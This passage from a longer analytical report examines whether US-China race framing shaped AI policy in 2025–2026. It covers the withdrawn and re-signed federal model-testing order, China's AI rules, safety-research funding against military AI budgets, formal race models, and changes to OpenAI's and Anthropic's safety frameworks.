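New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, despite the threat of a federal lawsuit. Companies had lobbied her to soften the legislature's version, and she had negotiated amendments that did so and brought it closer to SB 53. She presented the two laws as a common standard. New York's law gave companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

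The administration was also inconsistent about state laws. By May 2026 OpenAI was campaigning for state AI regulation, and people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved the effort.

The industry also tried to influence elections. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly. The group argued that laws like his would help China win. Bores lost his race for Congress, but Transformer judged in November 2026 that the industry's groups had done poorly in the midterms overall and that groups favoring AI safety had done well. It also found little sign that AI had decided many contests, so the results are better evidence of the limits of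 the industry's money than of what voters thought of the race argument.

### Why Trump cancelled the testing order

The federal order began with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

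White House officials then drafted an order that dealt mostly with the government's own computer security. The disputed part was a voluntary testing program. A developer could ask the government whether a new model was capable enough at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could let officials examine it for up to 90 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". Many reporters described this as 90 days before public release, but public release could come later than the release to partners. The drafters specified that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

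In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call the measure Trump cancelled about as modest as any the federal government could have put on paper. Several companies already had agreements to let CAISI, the renamed AI safety institute, test their models before release, and the measure was a more formal version of that arrangement.

The White House called off the signing of an AI executive order on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited technology executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him more fully, praising AI for creating jobs and saying that the order "could have been a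 blocker".

Sacks had made a similar argument to Trump that morning. He had left his White House post in March but still advised the president, and officials who briefed him that week believed he supported the order. On Wednesday night he began to object. In *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), a senior White House official said that Sacks then called Trump without anyone's knowledge and "derailed it". The official and another person said he argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. He also feared that a later administration could make the voluntary program mandatory.

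Trump publicly gave China as his reason that same day, and he had just heard the argument from an adviser he trusted. Few other AI safety decisions have such direct evidence of race framing. But people close to the events also gave several other explanations.

One explanation for the delay is that Trump didn't want to regulate AI in the first place. In *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, Axios quotes a source who said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". This is believable because Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order the previous year without mentioning China. Someone who already dislikes a rule will easily accept a warning about China, and Trump might have cancelled his own order even if Sacks had talked only about bureaucracy.

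Another explanation is pressure from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both ran companies developing advanced AI. The *Washington Post* reported that they had also called Trump to talk him out of signing. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) records their denials. Musk wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign, and that he still didn't know what the order contained. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump after the decision. Axios reported that both men and Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not settle who called before the decision. The evidence for Sacks's call is much stronger.

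Sacks's calls and the race argument can both be part of the explanation, because China was one of the arguments he made on those calls. It is harder to tell whether his access to the president or what he said mattered more. An unknown analyst with the same warning about China would not have reached the president at all.

Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to absent executives. SiliconANGLE names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Zuckerberg as invited guests who could not come. Their absence could explain why Trump postponed the ceremony, but not why his aides then cut the review period. If poor turnout had been the main problem, they could have kept the text and picked another date. Instead, Trump signed a changed text without a ceremony.

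The companies' commercial interests explain the change better. Industry officials had asked the White House to shorten the period from 90 days to 14. A company that waits three months to release a model loses customers to competitors that don't wait, and most of those competitors are American. But not all the companies wanted the order dropped. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary testing.

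Government agencies were also fighting over who would be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing, intelligence agencies wanted to lead it instead, and one industry source questioned why the Treasury had any part in finding security flaws. These disputes made the order easier to stop, although officials had agreed on a text by the time Sacks called.

### What changed in twelve days

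Trump's aides reportedly changed little between the leaked May draft and the signed order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identifies only one change, which shortened the review period from 90 days to 30. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), keeps the program voluntary and retains the clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

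A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with more than this, saying he secured both the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed to make testing mandatory. According to the article, he and an economic official also wanted the clause against licensing. But that clause and the voluntary terms were already in the May draft, so his May 21 call did not produce them. He may have won them in earlier negotiations or prevented officials from removing them.

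The order came back because its supporters kept working on it. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, along with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only get more powerful. On June 1, Wiles, Bessent and others discussed the text at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved it that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

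Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release. That would have been much stricter than either version of the order.

Nothing important about China changed in those twelve days. If Trump had cared only about the American lead, and any review threatened it, he should have refused the second order too. Sacks said 30 days was a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). On his account, the race argument had been an objection to the length of the review, and a shorter review resolved it.

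In June he said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports. If the delay came straight out of that lead, a full 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day wait a ninth to a sixth.

But researchers could keep building the next model while officials examined the last one, so a wait before release would not pause development. A fixed wait would delay every release by the same amount, and the delays would not add up from one model to the next. It could still cost companies revenue that they need for research. It could also overload the reviewers, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90-day period had real drawbacks, but think the security was worth them.

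The race argument most likely helped delay the order and shorten the review, but it did not defeat the idea of testing. The size of that effect is uncertain because the companies wanted a shorter review for ordinary business reasons. Supporters of the order used the same language as its opponents. A White House spokesperson said it would cement America's "continued global dominance", and Anthropic called it a step toward strengthening American leadership.

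It is hard to judge how much safety the government gained. On August 3, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the detailed testing framework but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* and asked which models it covered. Conner's description gives some support to Sacks's fear that a voluntary program would become mandatory, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the framework.

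### China regulated AI and caught up anyway

The argument against the order assumed that rules slow a country down. China is a test of that assumption because it has had binding AI rules since 2021. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen national regulations there. The 2023 regulation on generative AI has mattered most.

Before offering a model to the public, a company must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subverting the state to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". The company must also screen its training data. More recent rules require labels on AI-generated content and are meant to prevent psychological harm to users. Both versions of Trump's order were far less demanding.

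The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. In mid-2023 the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones and the gap looked likely to grow, but Chinese companies largely caught up. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes to their greater capital and computing power.

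Sheehan does not credit regulation with China's progress. He thinks money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. He also thinks the way Beijing regulated helped limit the damage. The government issued narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and gave officials years of practice with the technology.

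This is strong evidence against the claim that any serious regulation makes a country lose the race. It is weaker evidence that regulation doesn't slow a country down, because China might have caught up sooner without it. Beijing seems to have believed that its rules were slowing China down, since it softened them in 2023 when it felt behind. A test of political answers may also affect a company differently from a test for dangerous capabilities, because passing the first mostly means training a model to avoid certain subjects, while failing the second could mean not releasing the model at all.

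### Agreements between the rivals

By delaying the testing order, the race argument also briefly delayed talks with China. According to WIRED, Bessent wanted to explore a similar arrangement with Beijing for advanced AI, but talks had been on hold while the administration settled its policy at home.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could matter if, for example, an AI system attacked computers in one country and that country's government had to decide quickly whether the other had ordered the attack. But the Chinese statement gave few details, and neither country promised to test or limit its models. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards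 while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Trump and Xi repeated this disagreement in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi may be sincere, but his position also suits China, because a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the country ahead.

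Trump told NBC after the meeting that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance. Neither government has confirmed the phrase in its published statements. Even if Trump's words are accurate, they describe a shared interest rather than an agreed rule.

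The next day, Bessent said more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

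The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials can evidently describe AI as a race and still agree on limits, at least when neither side has to give up anything it wants. Neither leader has much to gain from weapons that could start a war without his approval. Testing commercial models is harder to agree on, because delay would be a disadvantage and the two governments would have to trust each other's companies.

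### Is Europe's delay the same argument?

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose new duties in August 2026 on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment passed that year delayed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Fear of falling behind was part of the debate. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China, which he called an "existential challenge". A year later he urged the EU to pause the high-risk rules. His warning involves rivals and grave stakes, so it comes close to race framing. But he was worried about slow growth and weak companies, which Europe could recover from without beating a rival.

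The Commission also had a practical reason for proposing the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready, so some postponement would have been likely even without Draghi's report.

The EU's choice of which duties to delay also suggests that its motive was not a race for the most powerful AI. The postponed duties mainly address discrimination, product safety and other harms from particular uses. The act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the delay did not cover them. A government that feared losing a race to build such models would have tried to weaken those duties first, as France, Germany and Italy did in 2023.

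## Has race framing moved money towards or away from safety research?

There is no sign that race framing has reduced total funding for AI safety research. Philanthropists provide most of the money outside the AI companies, and they have given much more since 2024 for reasons that have little to do with China. Race framing has probably helped the U.S. government's small model-testing center ask for a bigger budget. But the center would get only $16 million more, while the Pentagon has requested tens of billions for military AI.

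### Who pays for safety research

For most of the past decade, a few donors provided nearly all the money for safety research, so a single gift could look like a trend. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI made 2017 an exceptional year for funding, but it came in March, four months before China published its national AI plan. The FTX Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August 2022, but it closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Giving by the main funders grew by an average of only about $13 million a year from 2014 to 2024, so swings like these could easily hide an effect of race framing.

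Recent sums are much larger. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from an online platform for funding such projects, lists the main donors, using public records and some guesswork.

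| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
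| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals are approximate, partly because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The forecast for 2026 also looks high. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list of them. Longview's figure comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's figure includes other causes. Some commitments also cover several years, such as Coefficient Giving's $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Still, if Coefficient Giving met its target and nobody else gave anything, the 2026 total would be more than 75% higher than the 2025 total.

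Coefficient Giving says it made the increase mainly because many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and because it wants safety organizations to be ready for the new donors it expects. Its explanation does not mention China.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total jumped in 2026 because Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, joined Jaan Tallinn in funding it and provided $29 million. The fund mostly distributes money from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its annual total had stayed between $33 million and $41 million from 2023 to 2025. The field depends so heavily on a few donors that a total can double because one of them changed their mind.

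Governments have spent far less. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, has more than £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. CAISI, the renamed American AI safety institute, has a budget of about $11 million a year. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

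AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety. Staff numbers and typical salaries suggest that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture together spent between $19 million and $54 million in 2023. Counting all their computing power would probably raise that total. Their gifts to outsiders are easier to see. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, started a safety fund of a little over $10 million, but the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. Nvidia sells computing power and set that value itself, so the gift may cost the company much less.

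### What counts as safety

People differ on what counts as safety funding. Coefficient Giving put its 2025 commitments at $351 million, while Manifund added up the public records of two of the foundation's funds and got $409 million, 17 percent more.

Renaming a program can change a funding total just as easily. Suppose a government spends $10 million each year testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. If officials call this "AI safety" one year and "AI security" the next, a search of budgets for "safety" will show a $10 million cut and a search for "security" will show a $10 million increase, even though the same people may be running the same tests.

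The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, so a count of spending on institutes with "safety" in their names would show both governments' totals falling to zero. That count would miss the Alignment Project, which is safety research by almost any definition but belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute.

It is better to look at what the money buys, though that takes some judgment. NIST requested an extra $16 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of what AI systems can do, how they could fail and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of this could make AI safer, but some of it may have more to do with politics. CAISI would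 also study Chinese models and track AI progress around the world, which may be useful to officials without making any system safer.

An increase in an agency's total budget can also mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for more NIST funding, reported that Congress had raised the agency's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Almost all of the increase was for projects that members of Congress had requested, many of them construction work outside the agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that without those projects the budget rose by only about 2 percent, and that funding for the agency's laboratories fell slightly.

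### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon requested $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $874 million in fiscal 2022, according to FedScoop. Fox News reported that the 2023 request included no total for AI and that the 2024 request was $1.8 billion, so the figure for the year just before the largest increase is missing.

Even the published totals depend on what officials choose to call AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* searched the budget request for AI terms and found $1.6 billion of research in the army, navy and air force. When the search also included "autonomy" and "autonomous", the total across the budget was more than $7.9 billion, over nine times what the Pentagon said it wanted for AI the following year.

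Officials cited China as a reason to spend more. In Defense One's *New Tech Budget Request is the Defense Department's Largest Ever* (2022), Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that efforts to outpace China were driving up the share of spending on emerging technology. But citing China did not guarantee steady funding. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to buy large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) reports that by 2025 the program was "limping along" without consistent funding, and Congress was complaining about its slow progress.

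For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has requested $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the armed services' command systems, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. That is about 18 times the 2024 total of $3.2 billion for the same two purposes, based on figures in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*. Most of the increase comes from a single $46 billion item for computing infrastructure. Without it, the request would still be almost four times as large as in 2024.

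Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the budget of the group that took over Replicator would rise from $226 million to $54.6 billion.

Congress may not approve these sums. The Pentagon put the $46 billion and nearly all the drone money outside its regular budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon wants Congress to provide that money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

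The Pentagon's reasons for requesting the $46 billion only partly involve a race. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists deterring China as one of three top priorities, after defending the United States. But the department justifies the money mainly as a way to replace scattered, inefficient clusters of AI chips with shared ones, though it also hopes for an "enduring strategic advantage". It refers directly to staying "ahead of our adversaries" when explaining a $500 million item for demonstration projects.

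Race framing may have added to the Pentagon's $58.5 billion AI request, but nobody can say by how much. Spending on many other weapons would also rise under the total request of $1.45 trillion, and the war in Ukraine had already shown what cheap drones could do.

### A dollar of testing for every $1,800

The US government's 2027 budget requests include about $1 for AI safety testing for every $1,800 for military AI. For safety, NIST requested $27 million for CAISI, which consists of its existing $11 million and the extra $16 million. For capabilities, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists three AI items totaling $48.9 billion: $46 billion for infrastructure, $2.4 billion for secret projects called "AI-enabled deterrence", and the $500 million for demonstrations. The safety request is 0.055 percent of that total.

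The ratio changes a great deal depending on which spending is counted. Leaving out CAISI's $5 million for evaluations that promote American values reduces the safety total to $22 million, and adding the drone program raises the military total to $102.5 billion. With both changes, the ratio of safety to military funding is about 1 to 4,700.

One could get a higher estimate by counting all $73 million that NIST wants to spend on AI. The $46 billion is also meant to last several years. If the Pentagon spent it evenly over five, its AI spending in 2027 would be $12.1 billion, and the ratio of NIST's AI spending to the Pentagon's would be about 1 to 170.

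The main omission from the safety side is safety work within the Pentagon, such as checking that an AI system doesn't mistake a bus for a tank. The three items do not show this work separately. However, the Pentagon would have to spend about $460 million of the $48.9 billion on it for safety to reach even 1 percent.

Adding Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion would raise the ratio to about 2 percent, but a fair comparison would then also have to include American companies' spending on AI. Alvin Wang Graylin estimates that they spend most of a trillion dollars or more a year.

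### Did race talk move the money?

Philanthropic giving shows no sign that race framing cut safety funding. If race framing had done so, total funding should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, after alarm about China rose in 2017 and again in January 2025. But Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in 2025 and expected to more than double them again in 2026.

The closest thing to a cut is in NIST's accounts. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, Congress gave the agency $51 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38.2 million, or 75 percent. It committed about 97 percent of its quantum technology money and 98 percent of its biotechnology money, so something evidently held up its AI work in particular. The change of administration and the reorganization of the safety institute could both have delayed hiring and contracts. NIST planned to commit $70 million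 in 2026, more than Congress gave it for that year, so most of the shortfall seems to have been a delay.

The Trump administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funded some of the early safety research. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding for 2026. Race framing poorly explains the proposed cuts, because the foundation also funds research that makes AI more capable, which a government trying to win a race would have little reason to cut.

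Race framing may still have prevented safety programs from starting. Britain announced £100 million for its AI safety institute in 2023, while the much richer United States gives its counterpart about $11 million a year. But American spending was already low before DeepSeek, and Britain's prime minister at the time, Rishi Sunak, was unusually interested in AI safety. The comparison can't show what American officials would have spent if they had worried less about China.

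The figures fit better with the claim that race framing didn't affect safety funding while money for capability grew. The military requests did grow by far more dollars than CAISI's. But the Pentagon probably didn't take this money directly from safety, and the money probably wouldn't have gone to CAISI otherwise, because different subcommittees of Congress's appropriations committees draft the two agencies' regular budgets.

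Spending on capability could still hurt safety research. If companies and the military bid up the price of researchers and chips, each dollar of safety funding will buy less research. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for more computing power and for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". CAISI planned to hire AI research scientists for between $144,000 and $169,000, much less than leading AI companies pay.

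The strongest evidence that race framing raised any kind of safety funding is NIST's explanation of its request for an extra $16 million for CAISI. The agency said the money would speed up "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as the AI Action Plan proposed, and help CAISI study Chinese models. The $16 million was the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. With the money, CAISI expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

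NIST probably planned the increase before Claude Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, since agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House the previous September, so the Action Plan is a more likely cause. But an agency that wants more money has good reason to use the president's language, just as DARPA used Japan to sell its computing program. Race language also did not protect every program. NIST wrote that the country was in "a battle for global leadership" in quantum technology and biotechnology, but proposed cutting both by about a third.

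Congress has also used this language. *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill* (Friedman, 2025) quotes a description of the bill, which included money for NIST's AI work, as taking "a firm stand against Communist China's efforts to steal U.S. technology". The final agreement included at least $55 million for AI at NIST, but only "up to" $10 million of it was for expanding work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

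The Action Plan may also have led to some new safety research. It recommended a program very similar to AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation now run with CAISI. AI Forge pays universities to study how AI models reach their answers and how to control them, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

Public budgets don't clearly show what happened after 2017, because the government had barely started tracking AI spending. The White House published its first count of civilian AI research spending, about $1 billion, for fiscal 2020. The figures show that alarm about China did not raise every AI budget. Research reported to NITRD, a federal program that coordinates computing research, rose only 6 percent between 2022 and the 2024 request, while the Pentagon's AI request doubled.

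Race framing could also have raised philanthropic funding indirectly. Coefficient Giving is spending more partly because AI companies have progressed so quickly. If talk of a race made those companies build faster, it gave donors a reason to act sooner. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when enthusiasm about AI pushes up the company's value. But these increases in safety funding would come from making AI arrive sooner, which leaves researchers less time to use the money.

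## Have AI companies cut safety work because of a race?

AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises and reportedly hurried some of their tests, and they most often cite competition as the reason. But the competitors that matter most seem to be other American companies. Executives mention China when they want something from the government, and much less when they explain changes to their own safety practices. Google is the main exception. In February 2025, it referred to a global contest when it dropped a promise not to build AI weapons. In September 2026, the heads of three leading American developers agreed that AI progress should slow down. President Trump dismissed the idea, citing America's lead over China.

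### How a race could make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

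A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus a number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the front team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the front team chooses a safety level of 0.8. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the front team win, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. If the front team chose 0.9 instead, its rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.45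 it would get by losing.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams have correct information, but their formula can also be used to calculate what happens if a team is mistaken. In the table, enmity stays at 0.5, and the second team has correct information and can see what the front team has chosen.

| True lead | Lead the front team thinks it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
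|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Front team | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Front team | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Front team | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Second team, with safety just under 0.7 | About 30% |

When the leading team wrongly believes its rival is close behind, it quadruples the risk of disaster in a race it would have won anyway. An imaginary gap, like the missile gap of the late 1950s, could do harm in this way. If the leading team instead wrongly believes its rival is far behind, it loses the race, but everyone ends up safer than if it had known the truth. A team that mainly wants to win therefore has a reason to assume its rival is close.

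Race framing could also raise enmity. A politician who says the country will not survive a rival's victory is describing an enmity close to 1. If the lead stays at 0.4 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the front team cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent. With the same lead, the front team would take every precaution if enmity were 0.4 or less.

More information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams that don't know any capabilities, including their own, it is 60 percent.

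These numbers show the direction of each effect, but they don't measure the actual danger. In the model, there is a single finish line, every precaution slows a team down, and no customer or court punishes a careless team. A company whose customers will pay more for a reliable product has a reason to be careful that the model leaves out.

Companies can end up in such a race without any rivalry between nations. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda says this is because "other firms are racing" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe,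 so it may as well try to win.

This gives firms a selfish reason to want common rules, since each might prefer a slower race but fall too far behind if it slowed down alone. Bueno de Mesquita therefore warns against assuming that executives who call for regulation are being public-spirited. In the model, one firm could also slow the others by committing itself to caution, if they believed the commitment. Limits on computing power do not always help, because when only a few firms are competing, extra resources can let each spend more on safety.

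There is some evidence that people behave roughly as in these models. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

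Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the results they had predicted. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those with 60 percent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns, and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The first pattern held up in every version of the analysis, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

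The researchers looked for these patterns only afterward, so another experiment should test them. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. All the pairs played the same competitive game, so the experiment can't show whether calling something a race makes people less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework includes a clause that comes close to the behavior in these models. The framework sets two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical." In biology, for example, a model is "High" if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until the company has worked out what safeguards the model would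 need.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, announce the change publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

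One reasonable argument for the clause doesn't depend on winning the race. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, refusing to answer the same question on ChatGPT protects few people. But the least careful developer could then lower the standard for everyone else, and a company that stays slightly safer than a reckless rival may still be reckless. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

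OpenAI did not say which developer it had in mind. DeepSeek had released R1 less than three months earlier, and a powerful Chinese model that anyone could download would fit the description, but so would an American one. OpenAI referred only to a "growing number of labs" building frontier models.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready. It had made that promise in its original framework of September 2023, the first of its kind. The new policy separates measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone.

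Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

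None of these explanations mentions China. One of the weakened promises, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation for the industry. This also suggests that China was not the main concern, because a company changing its policy mainly for fear of China would have had good reason to keep that promise, despite the expense.

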